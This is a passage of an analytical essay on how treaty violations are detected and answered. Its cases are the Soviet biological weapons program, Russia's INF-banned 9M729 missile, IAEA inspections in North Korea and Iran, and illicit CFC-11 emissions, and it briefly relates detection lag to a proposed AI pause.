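The Soviet Union announced in 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, so no other country had to prove it. In two later cases, the accused government denied violating the treaty for years. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program in violation of a convention it had signed in 1972, and Russia, by the American account, secretly developed a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited.

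After a breach like these, a government has to notice unusual activity, attribute it to a breach rather than to something the treaty allows, disclose what it knows to the other side and to its allies, and decide what to do. Noticing and attributing make up the detection lag, while disclosing and deciding are part of the response delay and take time before anyone builds anything in response.

### Germ weapons after the American halt

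President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program on 25 November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own program at about the same time. The Soviet program dated from 1928, and the expanded version would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war than natural strains. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts its staff at several thousand scientists and technicians.

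In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) cites it as a treaty that the US Senate ratified even though effective verification was judged impossible. The Soviet Union never complied and continued its existing program. Zilinskas lists the good prospects of keeping the work secret among six factors behind the Soviet decision.

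Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists in the secret Soviet program later recalled that the KGB told them in compulsory briefings that American weapons work was continuing. Some intelligence chiefs must have known this was false. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did the most to persuade the leadership to back the program, also wanted money for Soviet biology. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The American halt was real, and reporters had watched the stockpile being destroyed, but no tour could prove that the work had not moved to universities and private companies.

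### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and killed more than 60 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how the news reached the West. In October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. As more reports followed, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, so they had had part of the evidence for months without knowing that it mattered.

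Attribution seemed to follow quickly. In March 1980 an American intelligence committee concluded that the Soviet Union very probably still had an active weapons program at the site. The committee reasoned that the number of victims pointed to more anthrax than vaccine work or other peaceful research would need, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented in part, agreeing that weapons stocks were involved but seeing too little evidence that the facility was currently producing weapons.

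The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax was common among the region's livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was not convinced by the American account. Much of it rested on second-hand reports, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped investigate the US government's accusation that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that accusation had turned out to be unsubstantiated. After Soviet doctors presented their data in the United States in 1988, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

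Meselson was not able to visit Sverdlovsk until 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) established the source of the outbreak.

1. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
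2. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.
3. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, 2 April.
4. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday, but in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

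Bad meat would not have caused cases clustered along a line downwind of a laboratory. The study proved that the anthrax came from the laboratory, but not that the laboratory had broken the convention, which allows defensive research. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. According to Wampler and Blanton, people from the Soviet program later revealed that maintenance staff at an anthrax production plant had failed to replace a filter.

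### A defector and an admission

Much better evidence about the program as a whole came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British quietly shared his account with the United States, according to the National Security Archive. *Planning a Plague* reports that he described a project, begun in 1984, to develop antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. The two governments protested jointly to Moscow in April 1990, and President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher each raised the matter with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in June. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while rebuffing these protests.

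The public learned little of this at the time. According to The Spectator (1993), the British press had not mentioned Pasechnik's name before January 1993. The Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after he defected, and both governments had much else to settle with Gorbachev, which may explain why they kept quiet.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was leading independent Russia by 1992. That February he told Bush privately that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so publicly, 21 years after the secret edict. In September Russia promised to open its military biological institutes to American and British visitors, but it never did, and under Vladimir Putin it went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

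### A renunciation without conditions

Throughout the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but the United States did not resume making biological weapons. Doubts about the evidence cannot fully explain this, because by 1990 the US government had Pasechnik's detailed account and still only protested.

A better explanation is that the American halt was unconditional. Nixon gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it and did not make the decision depend on Soviet restraint, whereas Eisenhower had offered in 1958 to stop nuclear tests unless the Soviet Union resumed them. Nixon's government had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful, and a Soviet stockpile did not make an American one more useful. To protect itself against a germ attack, the United States needed vaccines and antibiotics, and it could threaten nuclear retaliation.

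In Gan's terms, the United States expected to gain less by restarting than by continuing to abstain, so a threat to restart would not have been credible. Faster detection could have embarrassed the Soviet Union sooner, but it could not have made that threat credible. The convention's survival is therefore weak evidence of how long detection can lag before a conditional pause breaks down.

### A missile tested in two ways

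The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was closer to a conditional pause, because each side wanted the other's missiles gone. Signed in December 1987, it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and inspected each other's sites until May 2001. After that, each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors.

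In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, explained how Russia had allegedly evaded the ban. According to his statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia began secretly developing a cruise missile called the 9M729, probably in the mid-2000s. The treaty did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, and Russia allegedly exploited a provision that let the parties test these on land from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

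- Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, as it could lawfully have done with a naval missile.
- It fired the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, as it could lawfully have done with a short-range ground-launched missile.
- Taken together, the tests gave it a missile that could fly a prohibited distance and that worked from a vehicle.

To recognize the breach, an observer had to establish that both kinds of test used the same missile. The design bureau was developing similar missiles at the time, and Coats thought Russia had expected parallel tests of permitted missiles at the same site to hide the violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) adds that a single flight reveals little about a cruise missile's range. The treaty defined range as the distance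 the missile could cover before running out of fuel, and a test can end long before that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins the tests, and the United States notices them |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | They brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
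| December 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | An American official publicly names the 9M729 |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests in 2008 but had learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. American officials had good reason to be careful. In 1987 President Reagan had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding a limit on underground nuclear explosions, after his agencies split three to three on the evidence. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that his successor withdrew the charge in 1990. Measurements at the Soviet test site had shown that American analysts had not properly accounted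 for its geology.

The delay in telling anyone is harder to explain. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START nuclear treaty while the Senate was considering it. The administration may also have wanted to gather more data or protect its sources. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the testing method helps explain why the government had not released "smoking gun" evidence earlier.

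### What Russia said

Russia could deny the violation more easily while the United States withheld details. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States had published its name. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* attributes that disclosure to Christopher Ford of the National Security Council. Russia then said that the 9M729 was an upgraded version of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 kilometers in a test at its maximum range in September 2017. A deputy foreign minister called the American claims "fabrications".

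Russia made accusations of its own about rockets that the United States used as targets in missile-defense tests, armed drones, and launchers at a missile-defense site in Romania that it said could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States demonstrated that the launchers could not be converted. American officials refused, because looking at a missile does not reveal its range, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

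The Russian account did not address the long flights from a fixed launcher, which Coats said Russia refused to discuss. But the United States did not publish its flight data, so outsiders could not check the central claim.

### China and the American exit

When Trump announced the withdrawal, he said the United States was leaving because Russia had violated the treaty and China was not a party to it. China was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up, and Trump said that both Russia and China were expanding their forces.

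The timing suggests that the breach was not the only cause of the US withdrawal. In December 2017, a year after the reported deployment, the Trump administration was still calling the treaty a pillar of international security. Ten months later it decided to leave, although the main facts about the missile had not changed. The Diplomat pointed to a simpler explanation, national security adviser John Bolton, who had co-written a 2014 article titled "An Obsolete Treaty Even Before Russia Cheated". But in December 2018 the administration said it would suspend its obligations unless Russia returned to compliance within 60 days, which implies that compliance might have saved the treaty. However, Russian compliance would not have constrained China, which was not a party to the treaty. The breach probably gave the administration grounds for an exit that some officials already wanted.

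According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia's defense minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia could have left on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States as well. Japan had left the naval treaties in a similar way, after giving two years' notice. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while Russia built the banned missiles.

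### Where the years went

| Part of the delay | Soviet biological weapons | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About 8 years, from the 1971 edict to the first reports of the outbreak | Less than a year from the first tests, though several years from the start of development |
| Attributing | 5 months for most US agencies, and 10 years until a senior insider confirmed it | About 3 years |
| Disclosing | Days or weeks in 1980, but over 2 years for Pasechnik's account | About 18 months to Russia, and two and a half years to the public |
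| Deciding | 6 months from the defection to a joint protest, and no rearmament | Over 4 years from the public accusation, plus 9 months until withdrawal took effect |

Detection lag accounts for only about three of the eleven years between the missile's first tests and the withdrawal. The rest was response delay. The United States began research on a missile of its own in December 2017, which the treaty allowed, but it still had none to deploy when it withdrew.

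The lag condition shows roughly how much this delay increased the incentive to cheat. This example assumes a yearly payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race, with a 10% discount rate. If the response takes effect after eleven years, cheating is worthwhile once an unanswered breach yields more than 4 a year. If the response had taken effect after three years, when the United States had worked out what it was seeing, a breach would have had to yield more than 8.7 a year. The example also assumes that Russia valued the treaty, which its complaints about its neighbors make doubtful.

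### Effective verification

During the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty, arms negotiator Paul Nitze said verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that the Reagan administration had replaced the 1970s term "adequate" verification with "effective" verification.

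Nitze's standard in effect requires the detection lag to fit within the response window. It had to tolerate small violations. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports Nitze's admission that no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had missiles of a type the treaty banned, and it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to three allies without declaring them. American inspectors at Soviet sites had not discovered this. Nitze argued that a hidden force large enough to matter would become steadily less reliable because its owner could not flight-test it. This argument did not apply to the 9M729, which Russia tested openly as if it were something else.

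The United States detected Russia's 9M729 missile early enough to meet Nitze's standard. It understood the tests by late 2011, about five years before the missile's reported deployment. But it did not use those years to deny Russia the benefit of the violation, which supports Fred Iklé's warning that detection alone does not deter.

Officials disagreed about whether there was much benefit to deny. James Mattis, about to become defense secretary, wrote in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. Russia already had other ways to hit the same targets, and in 2015 its ships had fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria more than 1,500 kilometers away. Coats was more worried, and described the new missiles as cheap, hard to destroy and able to threaten most of Europe. The standard gives no way to choose between these judgments, and a government that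 wants to avoid a confrontation can always call a breach insignificant. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. That requirement fits the 9M729 case well, because no single test revealed the breach.

The biological convention did much worse. The older Soviet program had already turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons by the time the Soviet Union signed the convention, so early detection could not have kept them out of Soviet hands. Other countries could still have made new weapons less useful by preparing medical defenses, but they needed to know which germs to expect. Western governments learned of the antibiotic-resistant plague five years after work on it began, and only because Pasechnik defected.

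The military significance of these weapons was uncertain even in Moscow, where commanders had considered scrapping the old program in the late 1960s. Former Soviet scientists thought the weapons would most likely be used against China, or against the survivors of a nuclear war with the United States. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack with them.

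## Nuclear breakout time in North Korea and Iran

Nuclear inspectors have agreed deadlines for detecting a breach, unlike the officials who argued over the INF Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, sets a deadline for each kind of material based on how long a country would need to make bomb parts from it. Negotiators used similar estimates when they tried to restrain Iran in 2015. An earlier agreement with North Korea froze the program that was closest to producing a bomb but left a slower one largely unmonitored.

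### A deadline for each material

The IAEA begins with the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It then estimates how long the country would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gives these figures for countries where it has not ruled out secret nuclear activity:

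| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

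Separated plutonium is almost ready for use, so it has the shortest deadline. Irradiated fuel is so radioactive that a country has to work behind heavy shielding to dissolve it and extract the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

The agency assumes that the country has already built its conversion plants and tested the other parts of a weapon, which probably overstates how fast most countries could move. But the goals are at or above the top of each range. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals also leave no time for a response.

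Inspectors can also miss a diversion. When they check a sample of a country's material, the IAEA plans for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance. It usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times, and describes how the agency plans inspections around each country's possible routes to a weapon.

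### Predictable and random inspections

The length of the lag also depends on whether a country can predict when inspectors will look. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studies a game in which a violator gains from every month it goes undetected. In a simple case, inspectors look once during the year and again, thoroughly, at the end, and they always find a breach that has already begun.

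If a violator knows that the first inspection falls at the end of June, it can start on 1 January or 1 July and go undetected for six months. No other date for a single announced inspection would shorten the longest time a violation could go undetected.

Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, worked out how to choose the date at random. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the solution for one inspection. The chance that it has taken place by time t, measured as a fraction of the year, should be −ln(1 − t), which reaches 100% after 7.6 months. A violator then faces the following prospects:

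- If it starts on the first day, it goes undetected until the inspection, which comes after 4.4 months on average.
- If it starts after three months, there is a 29% chance that the inspection is already over, which gives it nine months. There is a 71% chance that the inspection is still to come, on average 2.6 months later. The overall average is again 4.4 months.
- If it starts after 7.6 months, the inspection is certainly over, and the violator has the 4.4 months until the end of the year.

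Whenever the violator starts, it gets at most 4.4 months on average before detection. With three inspections a year, that maximum falls to 3 months if the inspections are predictable and 1.8 months if they are random. To reduce it to one month, an agency would need eleven evenly spaced inspections but only six random ones.

This advantage disappears if the violator can watch the inspectors come and go, because it can wait until they leave to start. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) therefore assumes "silent" inspections, which the violator notices only if they raise an alarm. Remote cameras can meet this condition more easily than inspectors who need visas.

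Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates how large a penalty must be to deter a violator. For one visible inspection that misses an earlier breach with probability β, the penalty must exceed what the violator gains in 12/(2 − β) months. That is six months' gain if the inspection never misses a breach, 6.3 months' if it misses 10% of breaches, and ten months' if it misses 80%, as the IAEA's low-assurance checks do. False alarms raise the required penalty further because they also harm a country that complies.

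An average lag is less useful when the gain becomes permanent at breakout. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this case with a "critical time" within which inspectors must find the breach. If breakout takes three months, a violator can always avoid a single announced inspection. If inspectors instead inspect at the end of March, June or September, chosen at random, they have a one in three chance of finding a breach in time, no matter when it begins before October. That would just meet the 32% threshold in Gan's example of an AI pause, but not the 89% needed when the prize is 20.

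### The freeze at Yongbyon

In the early 1990s, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times and might be hiding more plutonium. North Korea refused inspectors access to two waste sites that could have settled the question. In spring 1994, it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, at least three significant quantities. By the IAEA's figures, North Korea could have been one to three months from turning that plutonium into weapon parts.

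That October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the reactor and the separation plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and let inspectors stay. In return, an American-led consortium would deliver 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and build two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until much of that construction was complete.

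The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and inspectors on site could confirm it. Suspicion shifted to places they could not visit. In 1998 American analysts thought an underground site at Kumchang-ri might hide a reactor or a separation plant. North Korea eventually let in an American team, which found empty tunnels in May 1999, about nine months after the suspicion became public. The false alarm did not end the agreement, partly because the United States was able to inspect the site.

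Uranium enrichment was much harder to check. A plant full of centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium, fits inside an ordinary industrial building and gives off little heat. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants in both countries.

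### What the United States knew in 2002

By the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was buying materials on a much larger scale. In an estimate for Congress that November, the CIA said that the effort had begun about two years earlier and that North Korea was building a plant that could eventually make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

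James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang in October 2002. His delegation understood one of them to have admitted the program, but North Korea later said the official had only asserted a right to nuclear weapons. In November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By October it said it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods, and three years later it tested a bomb.

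The dispute over the evidence was mostly about the scale of the program. Selig Harrison, a journalist and Korea specialist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2005 that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact. Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the agreement, and Mitchell Reiss, a former State Department official, replied that the evidence of cheating was strong. In 2007 an intelligence official told senators that the agencies were highly confident about the purchases but only moderately confident that the program still existed. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The visit proved that North Korea had mastered enrichment by 2010, but it did not establish how far the program had got in 2002.

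If the CIA's dates were right, detection took about two years and left perhaps two or three more before the plant could produce much, so the United States probably found the breach in time. But its main penalty, stopping the oil, gave North Korea a reason to end the freeze on its plutonium program. That program was only months from producing weapon material, much closer than the plant was.

Officials who favored cutting off the oil could reasonably argue that further shipments would reward cheating. North Korea had complaints too, since work had barely begun on the new reactors it had been promised for about 2003. Smaller penalties, like the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, might have let the United States respond to the enrichment program without losing the inspectors at Yongbyon. They would also have required less certainty about the program's scale.

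### A year's warning in Iran

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. American officials wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which they defined as the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. Building the bomb would take longer, but that work could be done in small workshops on military bases, which were harder for governments to watch than large enrichment plants.

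A rough calculation shows how the limits produced the extra months. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, produces about 0.9 units a year.

1. One significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of work.
2. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which together do about 4,550 units a year.
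3. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. That is about a quarter of the low-enriched uranium needed for one bomb, and using it would cut the remaining work to about 4,400 units.
4. Dividing 4,400 by 4,550 gives a little under twelve months.

Before the limits, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tons of low-enriched uranium. Most of the work of enrichment comes in the early stages, so with a full supply of low-enriched uranium, making enough material for one bomb takes only about 1,500 more units of work. The same calculation then gives a breakout time of two months. Reducing the stockpile therefore mattered more than halving the number of centrifuges.

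These figures apply to known plants. Iran had hidden plants before, and Western governments exposed one at Fordow in 2009, at least two years after construction began. The 2015 agreement therefore gave inspectors access to uranium mines and mills and to workshops that made centrifuge parts, as well as continuous monitoring of the enrichment plants. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium and centrifuges without inspectors noticing that any were missing at any of these stages. Iran could delay inspectors' access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days before it was in breach of the agreement.

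The agreement also limited the response delay. A government could bring a complaint to the UN Security Council after up to 35 days of discussion. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action. An access dispute and a complaint that both took the maximum time would use up about three months, leaving roughly nine to find the breach. Sanctions might take longer than that to change Iran's behavior, so the threat of military action was also important.

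### The American withdrawal

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its nuclear limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. A week before the announcement, Israel had displayed files from Iran's past weapons work, which gave critics more reason to distrust Iran but did not show that it was exceeding the limits. Faster detection could not have prevented the withdrawal, because inspectors had no breach of the enrichment limits to detect.

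The agreement was much better at deterring Iran than at deterring the United States. Inspectors could catch Iran violating it, and any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions. Iran's only comparable threat was to resume enrichment. It waited more than a year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade, then in July 2019 began to exceed the limits in announced steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

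In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions that August, and the sanctions returned in September. The mechanism worked as intended, but by then Iran had been over the limits for six years.

The size of Iran's remaining uranium stockpile is uncertain. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency cannot establish where the material is now. The estimate is for uranium enriched to 60%, so the stock would contain more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but it has been unable to check this stock for nearly 18 months.

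Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Going from there to enough for one bomb takes only about 60 more separative work units, which 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could do in five days. Iran is unlikely to have that many working after the bombing, but about 800 could do it in a month. A plant that size would be far easier to hide than the one at Natanz that inspectors used to monitor.

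A second war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 13 November, the IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). As of early December, inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025.

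### When inspections help an attacker

Iran's reluctance fits a general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Governments could often verify an agreement if they allowed enough access. But the same access may reveal military weaknesses, and the other side may prefer exploiting them to keeping the agreement. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without making the inspected country too vulnerable.

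The need for transparency depends on how fast a country can arm. Leaving aside discounting, their condition for deterring secret arming is

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a month of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it that month if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G is what the violator gains by being armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of a month's work. Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5. Monitors then need about an 11% chance of detection each month if λ is 5%, and about 28% if λ is 10%. If inspections intrusive enough to give more than a 20% chance would also make an attack tempting, an agreement is possible when λ is 5% but not when it is 10%.

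Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which by their account had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq, like Japan when it refused to describe its battleships in 1938, had something else to protect but behaved much like a government in breach.

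It is harder to accept their conclusion that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited presidential sites and found no active weapons program, but the United States still invaded four months later. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that the technical problems of verifying a deal matter only once both governments are willing to make one.

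Careful design can reduce the danger that monitoring will expose military secrets. During the INF negotiations, the United States dropped its proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which would have exposed its own secrets. The two sides instead accepted a sensor at a missile plant that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman see a similar compromise in the 2015 agreement with Iran, which provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran might have tested explosives for a bomb. Better access to the bases would have made cheating easier to detect, but it might also have helped the United States choose targets.

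Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections posed no such danger, a deal would be possible no matter how fast one side could arm. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as it could without a deal. This holds only if the deal has not slowed that response, as a long, complete halt to nuclear testing probably would.

The attacks since 2025 have made the security problem in Iran much worse. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran has cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear program. A government whose nuclear sites have been bombed twice has a reason to keep their condition secret, whether or not it is building a weapon. In the last quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

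## Banned CFC-11 emissions, 2012–2019

Scientists can detect a banned gas by sampling air that has blown out of the country producing it. They don't need that country's permission, whereas inspectors need Iran's permission to examine its uranium. In 2018, air samples from remote sites showed that somebody was making large amounts of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that every country had promised by treaty to stop producing by 2010. The breach had gone on for about five years by then, and scientists needed another year to trace much of it to eastern China. CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, called it the "first known substantive violation" of the treaty. No other government resumed production in response, and by the end of 2019 emissions were back to their earlier level.

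### Measuring a ban from the other side of the world

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used one of these chemicals, CFC-11, mainly in refrigeration and to form the bubbles in insulating foam. The treaty controls production and consumption, not emissions (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, 2021). Developed countries had to end production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Governments report their own figures, and from 2006 they reported almost no CFC-11 production.

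CFC-11 emissions continued after the ban because old foam and equipment, which still held about 1.4 million metric tons of the gas in 2008, leaked it slowly. To detect a breach, observers had to identify emissions beyond this leakage, which nobody could measure directly.

Two networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other by the international research group AGAGE, sample the air at places such as Hawaii, Tasmania and the South Pole. The air there is well mixed, so a dozen sites are enough to estimate the global average. Estimating emissions is then mostly arithmetic, as the rough calculation below shows.

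1. CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 57.5 years on average, so sunlight destroys about 1.7% of it a year. In 2007 the atmosphere held roughly 246 parts per trillion, or 5.9 million tons, and lost about 103,000 tons.
2. The measured concentration was falling by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 50,000 tons. Emissions must have replaced the other 53,000.
3. By 2015 the yearly loss was about 96,000 tons, but the concentration was falling by only 1.1 parts per trillion, or 26,000 tons. Emissions must have risen to about 70,000.

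Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tons a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016. That is an increase of 13,000 tons a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

### Ruling out the weather and old foam

Emitting an extra 13,000 tons a year changes the concentration by only about half a part per trillion, or 0.2%. Changes in the weather can have a similar effect. If the air circulates more slowly, less CFC-11 reaches the height at which sunlight destroys it, so the concentration falls more slowly even if emissions haven't risen. The team could not rule out this explanation when it presented the slowdown at two conferences in 2016.

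To test whether winds had caused the slowdown, Montzka and colleagues simulated the atmosphere with the actual winds of those years. The winds explained part of it, so the true rise in emissions might have been as little as half their estimate. But winds could not explain all of it, because no simulation with constant emissions reproduced the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres, which had widened by 50%.

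Old foam was an unlikely source too. To explain the rise, the share of its stored gas that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing old buildings should have released more gas in rich countries first, but American emissions were falling. New production was the remaining explanation. The researchers submitted their paper in November 2017, and *Nature* published it in May 2018.

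The paper also contained a clue that the emissions came from eastern Asia. Each autumn, air from eastern Asia reaches the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, the CFC-11 in that air began to rise and fall with other industrial gases that the region emits in large amounts.

### From a hemisphere to a province

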